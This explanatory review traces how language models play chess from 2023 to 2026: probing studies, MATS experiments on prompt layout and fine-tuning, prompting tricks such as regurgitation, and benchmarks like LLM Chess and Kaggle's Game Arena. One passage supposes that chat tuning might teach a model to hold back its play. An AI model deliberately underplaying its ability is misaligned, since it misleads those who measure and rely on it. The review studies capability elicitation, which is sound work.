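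A language model that learns from game records has a different limit. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) argues that a model that imitates the moves in its data can't be more skilled than the players who chose them. Iglesias's point about weak players suggests that this isn't strictly true, because a model that always plays the most common move avoids many individual mistakes. But the source of the games still matters. Karvonen found that a model trained on games in which Stockfish played was 100 to 200 points stronger than his Lichess model, although he tested both against Stockfish, which may have favoured the Stockfish-trained model. OpenAI's decision to leave out players rated below 1800 should help for the same reason.

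### What small models can show about OpenAI's

Karvonen's models show that learning to predict the next character of game records is enough to produce mostly legal play at a rating of about 1400, along with an internal representation of the board that affects the moves. The Othello research supports this with other model designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, to predict Othello moves and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

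But this doesn't show that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct represents the board in the same way. Outsiders never had access to its activations, so they couldn't probe or edit them. It read tokens larger than single characters, and OpenAI trained it on more than chess and tuned it to follow instructions. Even among Balogh and Jelasity's 24 models, which had the same design and differed only in their training, some were far easier to push into illegal moves than others.

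Karvonen's results on playing strength are especially hard to transfer to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. His data included many games by players below 1550, so his model had plenty of weak play to imitate after a strange opening. If OpenAI's collection contained only players above 1800, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have had to learn what weak play looks like from chess elsewhere on the internet. That would make it somewhat less likely that the model was imitating weak players when it struggled with Carlini's absurd game records, and somewhat more likely that it failed to track the position, than Karvonen's results alone would suggest.

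We also can't learn from small chess models what chat tuning did to GPT-4, because they weren't trained on English or conversations. Researchers could imitate the later stages of training within chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a model pretrained on human games, then given supervised training on written-out reasoning, and then reinforcement learning on puzzles. But the disclosure about GPT-4 raises the question of whether a chat model that learned from game records can still use what it learned when it receives the moves in a conversation. To answer that, testers had to go back to OpenAI's chat models and change the prompts.

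## 2024: testing whether the prompt format hides a chat model's skill

In the winter of 2023–24, researchers at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme in AI safety, gave gpt-3.5-turbo a large set of chess positions and varied how the prompt presented the moves. This chat model had produced an illegal output in 28 of Acher's 30 games against Stockfish. Evan Hubinger supervised the project, and the researchers published their results in June 2024 as "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation". They later gave the post a narrower title that a commenter had proposed, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024).

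*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already suggested, based on only six games, that GPT-3.5 plays better when it receives the complete game record.

### One move from each game

Acher's games ended at the first illegal output, so his weakest models produced very little data. The MATS researchers instead had the model choose the next move from a random point in each of about 6,800 recorded games. About 6,000 were Lichess games between people, with at least 30 minutes for each player. About 500 were between copies of Stockfish 16 at levels 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the other 300 or so were games that ChatGPT or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had played with various prompts.

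With this method, a prompt's results don't depend on how long the model lasts in a game. But in a real game, a model partly chooses the positions it reaches. Balogh and Jelasity found that their chess models seemed reliable mainly because they steered games towards familiar positions, which a model can't do when it starts in the middle of someone else's game. The illegal-move rates in this test may therefore be higher than the model's rates in its own games.

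The researchers only asked for moves from the third turn on, because a model that can see a few earlier moves is much less likely to write its own in the wrong format. They set the temperature to 1, which probably also raised the illegal-move rate, since Acher's model produced more games with illegal moves at 0.8 than at 0.

They counted two kinds of failure separately. The illegal rate is the share of positions in which the model wrote a chess move that the position did not allow. The invalid rate is the share in which its answer could never be a chess move, such as commentary or gibberish. Acher had combined the two, which made his 16% hard to interpret.

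They also measured regret, using Stockfish 16 as the judge:

regret = (evaluation after Stockfish's move) − (evaluation after the model's move)

If Stockfish rates the model's side half a pawn ahead after the best move but one pawn behind after the move the model chose, the regret is 1.5 pawns.

Regret is a less sensitive measure here than the illegal rate. It varies a lot between positions, so the averages are uncertain. It is also defined only for legal moves, so to compare several prompts fairly, the researchers used only positions where none of the prompts had led to an illegal move. If one prompt produces illegal moves in a quarter of positions, at least a quarter are excluded, probably the hardest ones. In most of the remaining positions, every prompt leads to a nearly perfect move.

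### The same game in two layouts

In the block layout, the user's message contained the whole game so far in SAN, with move numbers and no header, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" for the opening used earlier. The system message described the model as a chess tutor whose student sends game histories, and told it to suggest a move without commentary. Most versions also asked for a move at a 2000 Elo level.

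The alternating layout was the conversation form described in the first section, with each half-move in its own message. When the model played White, the conversation opened with an assistant message. Most of these prompts had a different system message that simply told the model to play a game of chess against the user. One version numbered White's moves, and another spelled the moves out in English, as in "pawn to e4" and "knight to f3".

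The system messages may confound the comparison, because one gives the model the role of a tutor suggesting moves and the other the role of an opponent playing a game. The researchers partly addressed this by also testing an alternating prompt with the tutor's instructions and the 2000 Elo request.

For comparison, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct continued a PGN record that ended where its move should go. The header was the one Acher had used, except that the result was always a win for the side the model was playing. Acher's header always gave the result as 1-0, which may have encouraged the model to resign as Black. With the altered header, a resignation would contradict the stated result whichever colour the model played.

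### Small changes in wording

Among the prompts that almost always produced a valid move before any fine-tuning, the best led to illegal moves in roughly 5% of positions and the worst in a little more than 25%. The alternating prompts did worse than the block prompts on both illegal moves and regret, though the two groups didn't look fundamentally different at this stage.

Removing the request for play at 2000 Elo from the block prompt changed the results very little. Telling the model that it was playing White also had little effect, although this was false in half the positions. Telling it that it was playing Black changed the results a great deal. Naming either colour made the model somewhat more accurate with that colour.

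Less predictably, the rate of illegal moves fell sharply when the researchers added "Output your move in algebraic notation without commentary" to the end of the user's message. The system message already contained much the same instruction. The added line may have helped because it came immediately before the model's answer.

Adding examples of the output format made the results much worse, which surprised the researchers. The examples were "Bb3", "O-O" and "aRxd3#", and the last of these is not correct SAN. A rook from the a-file that captures on d3 and gives checkmate is written "Raxd3#". Malformed moves hardly ever appear in game records, so this example may have contributed to the worse results by making the prompt look less like a text about real chess. The researchers didn't test a corrected version, so this explanation is only a guess.

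They also report that gpt-3.5-turbo was markedly better at choosing moves in games between players rated at least 1800 on Lichess than in games between players rated below 1400. They take this as a sign that the chat model, like a base model, simulates players of different strengths. That would fit Carlini's imitation explanation of the absurd move sequences. But games between weak players also contain stranger positions, which make it harder to keep track of the pieces, so this comparison, like Carlini's, can't separate the two explanations.

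No chat prompt came close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on legality. The completion model made an illegal move in about 0.25% of positions as Black and 0.1% as White. If the positions were split evenly between the colours, that is eight or nine illegal moves as Black and three or four as White, so the difference between the colours may be chance. Both rates are too far below 5% for chance to explain that gap.

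If errors are independent, an illegal-move rate of 5% per move means that 87% of games contain an illegal move within 40 moves. At 0.25%, the share is under 10%. So even with the best of these prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo would probably have failed to finish most of Acher's games. GPT-3.5 did better for the tester who played it on chess.com, with illegal moves in at most six of 19 games. That is a rate of about 1.3% per move or less, if the games averaged 30 moves. The model version and temperature may have been different, and that tester's model played its own games from the first move.

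The best chat prompts were much closer to the completion model on regret, and the researchers couldn't confidently tell them apart. When gpt-3.5-turbo found a legal move, it may have been choosing about as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which would mean that most of the chat model's handicap came from trouble following the rules rather than judging moves. However, the regret figures leave out positions in which any of the prompts failed, so a difference in skill in harder positions could be missing from them.

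### Fine-tuning on each layout

Training a model to use a poor prompt might remove the prompt's disadvantage. OpenAI let customers fine-tune gpt-3.5-turbo, meaning they could train a private copy further on their own examples. The researchers fine-tuned the model separately for each prompt using best-of-N, in which the model produces several candidate answers and the training uses the best one.

They explain why one might expect fine-tuning to remove the difference between layouts. Pretraining has already taught the model to choose a chess move from a game record, which is the part that takes the most training. Fine-tuning only has to teach it to use that ability with the new prompt. A modest amount of training should be enough for any reasonable prompt, and any further improvement would require the model to become better at chess, which is far harder. Fine-tuned models should therefore all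 end up at about the same level.

That happened among the block prompts, where the wording that had mattered so much before fine-tuning now made little difference to the illegal rate. But the alternating prompts stayed clearly worse, and the illegal rates formed two separate clusters, one for each layout. The alternating prompt with the tutor's instructions was also in the worse cluster, so the difference in system messages can't explain the split. Regret was also worse for the alternating prompts, though the difference was less clear.

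The researchers also checked how often each pair of models chose the same move in the same position. The five models fine-tuned on block prompts agreed with each other more than any other group did, which suggests that training made them behave almost identically. The models fine-tuned on alternating prompts did not converge like this, and they agreed with the fine-tuned block models less often than models given block prompts without fine-tuning did.

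Noise alone doesn't easily explain this last result. At a temperature of 1, a model that is less sure of its moves will agree less with every other model, and the alternating models were probably less sure. But the untrained block prompts were noisy too, and they still agreed more with the fine-tuned block models. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning on alternating messages had failed to activate the same chess-playing behaviour.

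The two layouts contain the same moves in the same order, and a person could convert one into the other by skipping a few lines after each move. The researchers think that a person who understands a position has little trouble with a different description of it, because people picture the board and think about that. One commenter replied that many people can't do this either, citing physics students who memorize answers and fail when the question is phrased differently.

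Another possible explanation is that the user and assistant markers between the moves interfere with tracking the board, before the model chooses a move. Karvonen's probes showed that his models tracked the board, but the models had learned to do so from millions of records in a single format. The computation that turns text into a board may work only on text that looks roughly like those records. Interference would mainly cause illegal moves, as happened in these tests, but nobody has probed gpt-3.5-turbo to check.

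### How much fine-tuning is enough

Commenters accepted that the layouts differed but suspected that fine-tuning could still close the gap. One asked how many training examples the researchers had used. This commenter suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo might need many more if it had never learned to play from alternating messages, but would have been surprised if it took a huge number.

The same commenter suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was too weak for the task. Companies often fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This takes less computing power but limits how much the model can change. If OpenAI used a very light version, as the commenter thought likely, the results may reflect the limits of the service more than those of fine-tuning in general. The researchers could not test this because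 customers could not choose a heavier method.

Chess may also be an unusual case, because GPT-3.5 had probably seen an enormous amount of it in one exact notation. The commenter compared giving the model moves in another format to making GPT-4 write in base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random letters and digits. GPT-4 can do this, but it performs worse. A skill learned from more varied text might depend much less on the format. A second commenter added that fine-tuning is sensitive to many small choices, including the random seed (the number that determines the random choices made in training), so one poor result is weak evidence of what careful fine-tuning could achieve.

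These objections limit the general claim in the original title, and the researchers' new title reflects them. But they don't affect the finding that, with the same model, training data and method, the block layout produced better chess than alternating messages. A test that used only alternating messages would have underestimated gpt-3.5-turbo, even after some fine-tuning.

None of the fine-tuned chat models made legal moves as consistently as the completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which the researchers had not fine-tuned on chess. They concluded that "either the chat format or the chat fine-tuning" was holding the chat model back, but they couldn't tell which because all their prompts to gpt-3.5-turbo went through OpenAI's chat interface. The prompts also differed because only the completion model received the header. Acher never tested a record without a header, and the presence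 of a header may do more than the names in it to mark the text as a game record.

### Thirteen models against Stockfish's lowest setting

Dynomight tested 13 models in November 2024, including several that other companies had released for anyone to download. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), all received the same query, and the one surprise was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

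The other results were very poor. Çıtak (2024), in *Apparently, LLMs are really bad at playing chess*, reports that a small Llama model from Meta lost all 50 of its games. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also did badly, in both its base and instruction-tuned versions, as did models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Cohere's Command-R. Best of AI, a site that summarises articles, reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won every game, even when Dynomight raised Stockfish's difficulty.

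Dynomight proposed four explanations, which Rauno lists:

1. Large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability.
2. OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
3. Something about the design of particular models matters. (All of them are transformers, the standard kind of network for language models, but transformers differ in their details.)
4. Different types of training data compete with each other.

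The large Llama 3.1 is the most useful test of the first explanation, because Meta released both the base model and a version with further tuning. If tuning destroyed chess ability, the base model should have played well and the tuned version badly, but both played badly. This surprised Rauno, who had assumed after the news about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct that base models were generally decent at chess. The first explanation also doesn't easily account for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which plays well despite being instruction-tuned.

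Other work makes the third explanation look weak. Seven different language models learned Othello in Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, and Karvonen's small chess models had a very ordinary design. If a 50-million-parameter model can learn to play from game records, it's hard to see which feature of a 70-billion-parameter model would prevent it from doing the same.

The fourth explanation is closely related to the second. A model has to spread its limited capacity over all its training data, so it may learn chess properly only if chess makes up a large enough share. On this view, a collection of games that would turn a small model into a fair player might have little effect if mixed with trillions of words of other text. Testing either explanation requires knowing what each company put in its data.

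Hackaday suggested that language models have at most seen some texts about chess and have no concept of the state of the board. This may be true of some of the models Dynomight tested, but it is wrong as a general claim, given OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-4's training data and what Karvonen found inside his models. The instruction-tuned Llama lost along with the base model, so the tests also don't support Çıtak's conclusion that instruction tuning greatly improves performance in specific domains.

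### What the losses can hide

The small Llama's 50 straight losses give only an upper limit on its rating. A model with an expected score above about 6% against Stockfish's lowest setting would have had less than a 5% chance of losing 50 games in a row. By the Elo formula, a 6% score corresponds to a deficit of almost 480 points. If the lowest setting plays at about 1,300, as Karvonen estimated, the small Llama was probably weaker than about 820.

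But a model rated 700 and a much weaker one rated 200 would both lose nearly every game. If chat tuning had lowered the large Llama's rating from 700 to 400, both versions would still have lost almost every game, and counting wins would show hardly any gap. So the small gap between base and chat models in other companies' families is good evidence that the base models can't play well, but much weaker evidence that chat tuning didn't weaken them.

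The prompt may also have put base models at a disadvantage. Some comments on Rauno's post were about giving base models instruction-style prompts. A base model treats opening instructions as more text to continue, and they make the prompt look less like a game record. Dynomight used the same query for every model, which kept the comparison simple but probably didn't show each model at its best.

The query also had the problem with spaces that Carlini had met a year earlier. If a record ends with "2. ", including the space, the model can't continue with its normal token for a space followed by a move. "Token healing" fixes this by removing the last token of the prompt and letting the model write it again, as long as the new text begins with the same characters. According to Best of AI, Dynomight considered this but chose a simpler method. Dynomight changed the software's grammar, a formal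 description of the answers the model may give, to make the space optional.

Besides fixing spaces, a grammar can admit only the legal moves in the position. The model then can't make an illegal move, and the result measures only how good its choices are. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a tester can't do it with a model behind a company's interface unless the company offers the feature. Otherwise, testers usually ask again after an illegal answer and, after some number of failures, play a random legal move.

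With ten attempts per turn, the effect of random moves depends heavily on how often the model's answers are illegal. If half are illegal and the attempts are independent, the program will need a random move only about once in a thousand turns. If 90% are illegal, it will need one on about 35% of turns, and the results will largely reflect random play. At temperature zero the ten attempts would be nearly identical, so a model that failed once would almost always fail all ten times. In either of the last two cases, a chat model could seem terrible at judging positions when its real problem is producing legal moves.

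People who run an open 70-billion-parameter model on their own hardware usually quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits so that the model fits in memory. This normally makes the model slightly less accurate, and the effect may be larger in chess than in ordinary writing, because a slightly odd word does little harm but one wrong square can make a move illegal or lose a piece. Quantisation is very unlikely to turn a player like gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct into one that loses 50 games out of 50, but it could hide some modest skill in a large base model.

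### Repeating the game before the move

Rauno suggested that better prompting might partly close the gap between OpenAI's own models. Within days, Dynomight published a follow-up trying this with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI chat model. Willison reports that after extensive work on the prompt, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Two changes helped most. The first was to include three example inputs, with valid moves, and their expected answers, which Willison describes as giving "a huge boost in performance". The second, which Dynomight called "regurgitation", was to have the model repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Given "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", GPT-4o would answer with something like "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6".

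Regurgitation largely gets around the chat interface. The provider's markers still separate the user's message from the answer, but the model writes out an unbroken game record before choosing a move. The text just before the new move therefore looks like the records in its training data, as it would through a completion interface. Willison thinks regurgitation works because repeating the moves helps the model reconstruct the state of the board. Both effects could be at work, and they are hard to separate because repeating the record always produces text in the familiar format.

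A participant in the March 2023 LessWrong discussion had already used this idea. But that person also checked each copy of the record, so nobody could tell how much the repetition itself contributed.

Examples made gpt-3.5-turbo much worse in the MATS tests, which seems to contradict Dynomight's results, but the two sets of examples were quite different. The MATS researchers gave three isolated moves to illustrate the format, one of them malformed. Dynomight gave complete inputs with correct answers, so the model could see how a valid game record leads to a valid move. The models were also different, so the two results don't show whether examples help or hurt in general.

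Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the results from prompting more convincing. In the MATS experiment, too, the choice of layout had mattered after fine-tuning. A tester who can afford only one of the two should therefore probably start with the prompt, which is also much cheaper to experiment with.

Dynomight measured the improvements against a weak version of Stockfish, so it is difficult to say how close GPT-4o came to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Against an opponent rated 1,300, a player rated 1,750 should score 93% and a player rated 1,600 should score 85%. A 150-point difference in rating would change the score by only eight percentage points, which could easily be lost in the noise over a few dozen games. GPT-4o was also a later and generally more capable model. If its base model was the stronger chess player, then "almost as good" would mean that much of its skill was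 still hidden.

### Damage, layout or data

In September 2023, Slatton blamed chat tuning for chat models' weak chess, and Acher agreed after his 878 games. By the end of 2024 there were enough comparisons to weigh this against two other possible explanations, the layout of the messages and the training data. Some of these comparisons changed more things at once than others.

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
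|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo with a block of moves or with alternating messages | Layout, and in most versions the instructions | Fewer illegal moves with the block, before and after fine-tuning |
| GPT-4o with a plain chat prompt or with examples and repetition | Prompt only | Large improvement, almost to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct or gpt-3.5-turbo with its best prompt | Tuning, interface, header and possibly the base model | Illegal moves in 0.1–0.25% of positions or in about 5% |
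| Open base models or their chat versions | Tuning | Small gap, with both playing badly |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct or text-davinci-003 | Model, and probably the training data | Illegal output in 16% or 98% of games against Stockfish |

The evidence for the effect of layout is the cleanest, because a tester can change the prompt without changing the model. GPT-4o played better with a better prompt and no retraining, so it must already have had the skill it showed. This rules out the strongest version of Slatton's claim, that tuning destroyed the skill, at least for GPT-4o. Tuning may still have made the skill harder to reach through an ordinary conversation.

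Prompt layout explains much of the chat model's illegal-move rate, but not all of it. In the MATS tests, switching from the worst prompt to the best reduced illegal moves from over 25% of positions to about 5%, which closed about 20 of the 25 percentage points between the chat model and the completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But even with its best prompt, the chat model made illegal moves at least 20 times as often as the completion model. This second comparison matters more for playing a complete game, because most games still fail at a rate of 5% per move.

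There are three plausible reasons for the remainder. Chat tuning may have damaged the model's ability to track the board or its habit of choosing moves that fit the game record. The chat markers may hurt play even when all the moves are in one block, because the model has to answer in a new message instead of continuing the line. Or gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have come from different base models, which would make the comparison less clean than their names suggest. Regurgitation's large benefit to GPT-4o supports the second explanation, because regurgitation puts the move back into a continuing line. It would have been interesting to see the MATS researchers' positions run with gpt-3.5-turbo and regurgitation.

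In a later discussion on LessWrong, one commenter doubted that chat tuning would affect a model's chess much, since few of the conversations used for it are likely to contain chess games, whereas pretraining included a great many. It also isn't obvious what human raters would reward. They might mark down illegal moves, which would help, or prefer an opponent that plays well but not too well, which would teach the model to hold back.

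This argument has some force, but training on material other than chess can also change how a model continues a text. Chat tuning teaches a model to respond helpfully to messages, often with an explanation, which is presumably why Acher's chat models tended to explain things instead of giving a move. Tuning might therefore make a model less likely to continue a game record, and so hurt its chess, even if the tuning data contains no chess games.

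Differences in training data are the most natural explanation for why the open base models lost with the same kind of query that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct handled easily. They are also the most natural explanation for why text-davinci-003 failed with a plain game record, since a prompt can't bring out a skill the model never learned. They can't explain why GPT-4o plays better with one prompt than with another, because its training data is the same both times.

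Later work also supports this. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, ChessLLM, on chess positions written in FEN and paired with the best move. It reached a rating of 1788 against Stockfish when it could draw ten samples, and they found that the quality of the training data made a difference. They call this rating "professional-level", but it is about the strength of a good club player. It almost exactly matches the level testers had estimated for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, though Acher's model didn't have the help of ten samples. A language model from outside OpenAI can therefore play at this level with enough suitable chess data, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's model succeeded because of a special design.

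Data probably determines whether a model has any chess skill, and for OpenAI's chat models the layout of the prompt determines how much of that skill appears. The harm done by chat tuning itself is the least certain of the three factors, because outsiders could not isolate it. To do so, they would need a base model that plays well and a chat version built from it. They would give both models the same plain game record without any markers, then give the chat version that record inside a conversation. The difference between the two models on the plain record would be the effect of tuning, and the difference between the chat version's two results would be the effect of the format.

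Anyone can run this experiment on an open model, because they control the exact text it receives. But the open models in Dynomight's tests played too badly to show any damage, and OpenAI's models, which played well enough, didn't allow the experiment. One commenter on the MATS post suggested training a model from scratch on half chess and half ordinary web text, mainly to study the limits of fine-tuning. Chat tuning that model and testing it both ways would supply the missing evidence. It would take less computation to start from an open model that someone has already trained to play, as Zhang and colleagues did, and measure how much of its chess skill remains after chat tuning.

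## 2025 and 2026: reasoning models on new chess tests

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, wrote on LinkedIn that ChatGPT had lost badly to the beginner level of *Video Chess*, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 games console. By his account, ChatGPT mixed up rooks and bishops, missed pawn forks (one pawn attacking two pieces at once) and repeatedly lost track of where the pieces were. ChatGPT's replies attributed the errors to the Atari's crude icons, but it played no better after Caruso switched to standard notation. He spent about 90 minutes correcting its errors about the position, often several times in one turn.

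This was a single game in an ordinary chat window, like GPT-4's loss to a 1990s chess computer two years earlier. Dynomight had already improved GPT-4o's chess greatly by giving it example games and having it repeat the game record, and nothing in Caruso's account suggests he tried either. His match gives a fair idea of what a casual user would get, but it is weak evidence of how well the model could play.

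By 2025, companies were selling reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Slatton had asked GPT-4 to reason step by step in 2023, but it still lost to a depth-1 engine. Larger tests in 2025 and 2026 showed that models trained to reason do much better.

### Chess through tool calls

In December 2025 Kolasani and colleagues published results for dozens of models on LLM Chess. On each turn the model starts a new conversation and picks one of three commands. One shows the board as a grid of chess symbols, another lists the legal moves, and the third plays a move in UCI format, as in "make_move e7e5". The model never sees the earlier moves, whereas gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played from the game record alone in 2023.

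Most models first played 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. A game still unfinished after 100 moves by each side counted as a draw.

| How the games ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model lost by failing to give a usable command or legal move | 24.4% | 71.9% |

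These averages overstate the performance of both groups because they exclude another 35 models that never finished a game, including four versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. In Acher's tests, by contrast, gpt-3.5-turbo finished a few games against a random mover and won them all.

GPT-4's results differ even more between the two tests. In Acher's test, GPT-4 played against a random mover and won all but one of the games it finished without an illegal output. On LLM Chess, it followed the protocol in all 33 games, and 30 of them reached the move limit. Its overall score of 45.5% implies that the random mover checkmated it in the other three, so it won none.

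With a list of legal moves, GPT-4 apparently stopped making illegal ones, but it no longer seemed able to win. It wrote only about eight tokens per move, showing almost no working, as in Acher's test. But Acher had given it the whole game in SAN, while Kolasani and colleagues gave it a board. The two tests also differed in temperature and perhaps in the version of GPT-4. Still, the simplest explanation is that much of GPT-4's chess skill depended on seeing a game record.

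The gap between the two groups in the table may not be due to reasoning, since the reasoning models were also newer on the whole. A better comparison is the same model at different effort settings, which control how much reasoning it writes. Against the weakest level of the Dragon engine, both models tested this way scored higher with more effort. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 10.6% at low effort, 39.5% at medium and 67.7% at high, while o4-mini scored 30.3%, 53.8% and 61.1%. The exact figures are rough because each setting had only about 30 to 40 games.

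### A rating of 758

The strongest model that Kolasani and colleagues tested thoroughly against Dragon was OpenAI's o3 at low effort. They estimated its rating at 758 on a scale tied to chess.com, where the average player is rated about 611. The random mover is rated −122 on the same scale.

We can check this estimate by working out a rating from each engine level separately, using the Elo formula and the 35 points that the researchers add because the model always plays Black:

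| Dragon level | Assumed rating | Score of o3 (low) | Rating this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 81.8% | about 550 |
| 5 | 750 | 71.9% | about 950 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | about 800 |

With about 33 games at each level, chance can't easily explain the 400-point difference between levels 1 and 5. Slow answers are a likely cause. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to respond within ten minutes, which the researchers counted as a loss in games against the engine. A model that loses some games this way whoever it plays can't score close to 100% against a weak opponent, so the formula rates it too low. The 758 rating therefore partly reflects the reliability of OpenAI's service. The researchers argue that a player who fails to move in time should lose, which is reasonable if the purpose is to measure how the system performs in practice.

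### Changing the board, the commands and the history

Kolasani and colleagues also varied the set-up for two reasoning models at low effort, o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini. Each variant played 30 games against the random mover. The table gives their scores.

| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, one command only | 71.7% | 96.7% |
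| FEN instead of chess symbols | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN, with no list of legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Standard, plus the earlier moves | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| One command only, plus the earlier moves | 66.7% | 95.0% |

With so few games, differences of about ten points or less may be chance. But o4-mini gained more than 20 points from either simpler commands or FEN, which is too large a difference to be chance. The way the standard set-up presented the game was evidently lowering o4-mini's score. FEN also includes castling rights, which the grid of symbols leaves out.

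The paper's main text says that o4-mini improved without the list of legal moves, scoring 86.7% compared with 73.3% in the standard setup. But that variant also used FEN, so the paper's appendix recommends comparing it with the FEN result of 95.0%. By that comparison, o4-mini did slightly worse without the list and Grok 3 Mini did much worse.

Adding the earlier moves barely improved o4-mini's score, but its blunder rate fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. Grok 3 Mini's blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. Scores against a random mover measure such improvements poorly, because a model can avoid blunders and still fail to force checkmate within 100 moves. In a larger set of standard games, Grok 3 Mini reached the move limit 63.5% of the time.

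The history test gave the earlier moves in UCI format, as in "1. e2e3 g8f6", where a PGN file would have "1. e3 Nf6". None of the variants included a normal PGN record, so these results are weak evidence of how reasoning models would do with the format that had worked best in 2023 and 2024.

Some models could also reason about chess much better than they could follow the protocol. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32.3% alone, and about 38% of its games broke off early. When the researchers combined it with GPT-4.1 models, which follow instructions well but are weak at chess, the score rose to 62.9% and every game finished. In this setup, DeepSeek-R1 was one of three models proposing an answer, and another model turned the proposals into a command. The same setup raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.9% to 78.9%. Games on LLM Chess therefore often fail because a model doesn't issue a command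 properly. The researchers also counted more unusable commands than illegal moves.

### Moves spread over a conversation

*ChessArena* tested models in a mode called Blindfold, in which the model receives the moves as a series of chat messages and has to work out the position. LLM Chess never used this layout, which had made gpt-3.5-turbo worse in the MATS tests. *ChessArena* used 1,000 positions, after an average of 47 conversation turns, and compared the results with those for the same positions given as FEN. The table shows how often each model chose a legal move without being given a list of legal moves.

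| Model | Reasoning model | Position as FEN | Moves as a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | No | 64.2% | 75.3% |

All four reasoning models did worse with the conversation than with FEN, some much worse, while the other three models did about as well or better. The researchers read the answers and found DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao trying to reconstruct the board move by move, which became harder as the conversation grew. They thought GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 were mostly guessing from the last move. GPT-4.1's choices partly support this. It was as likely to find a legal move with the conversation as with FEN, but it picked one of Stockfish's top three moves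 20.2% of the time, compared with 29.3% with FEN.

Guessing doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 chose more legal moves when they weren't given the board position. Perhaps models that answer without much reasoning can use a familiar sequence of moves better than FEN, which they have to decode. The comparison changes both the notation and the layout, so it can't show whether this is the reason. A third version with the whole game in one block would have helped.

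A reasoning model could in principle fix a badly laid-out prompt itself by copying the moves into a clean game record in its reasoning before choosing a move. Dynomight had to ask GPT-4o to do that. The DeepSeek-R1 results show that longer reasoning isn't enough if the model makes mistakes while reconstructing the position.

### Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs matches between language models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chess contest, in which 11 models available in February 2026 each played 40 games against every other model, 20 with each colour.

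On every turn the prompt contains the position in FEN and all the moves so far in PGN. The researchers included both because some earlier models had trouble reading FEN but handled the list of moves well. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step, play its strongest move and give its answer in SAN, but it doesn't list the legal moves. After an illegal or unreadable answer, the program says only that the move was illegal and asks again, up to three times. A fourth failure loses the game. The program accepts moves with small notation errors, such as a missing check sign. Acher had to decide how to treat some moves with errors like these.

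This setup comes much closer to giving models a fair chance than LLM Chess did, but it still isn't notation completion, because the game record is in the middle of a user's message, followed by instructions, and the model answers in a new message.

The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the Elo formula but fits all the players' ratings to all the results at once. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the researchers set the weakest model's rating to 0.

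| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 |
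| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | – |

With a lead of 316 points, Gemini 3 Pro should score about 86% against o3. The ranking doesn't follow the models' age or general ability very well. OpenAI's o3 ranked above the newer GPT-5.2, though their intervals overlap, and Claude Opus 4.5 finished nearly 300 points behind the much smaller GPT-5 mini. Differences in chess training data could explain this, as they probably do for the models of 2023 and 2024, but the companies haven't published enough to check.

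All the models tended to play the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second contest in which each game began with one of 20 popular first moves and replies. The two Gemini models swapped places, with 1263 for Flash and 1253 for Pro, and the ranking below them stayed the same. The leaders' results therefore didn't depend on one well-known opening.

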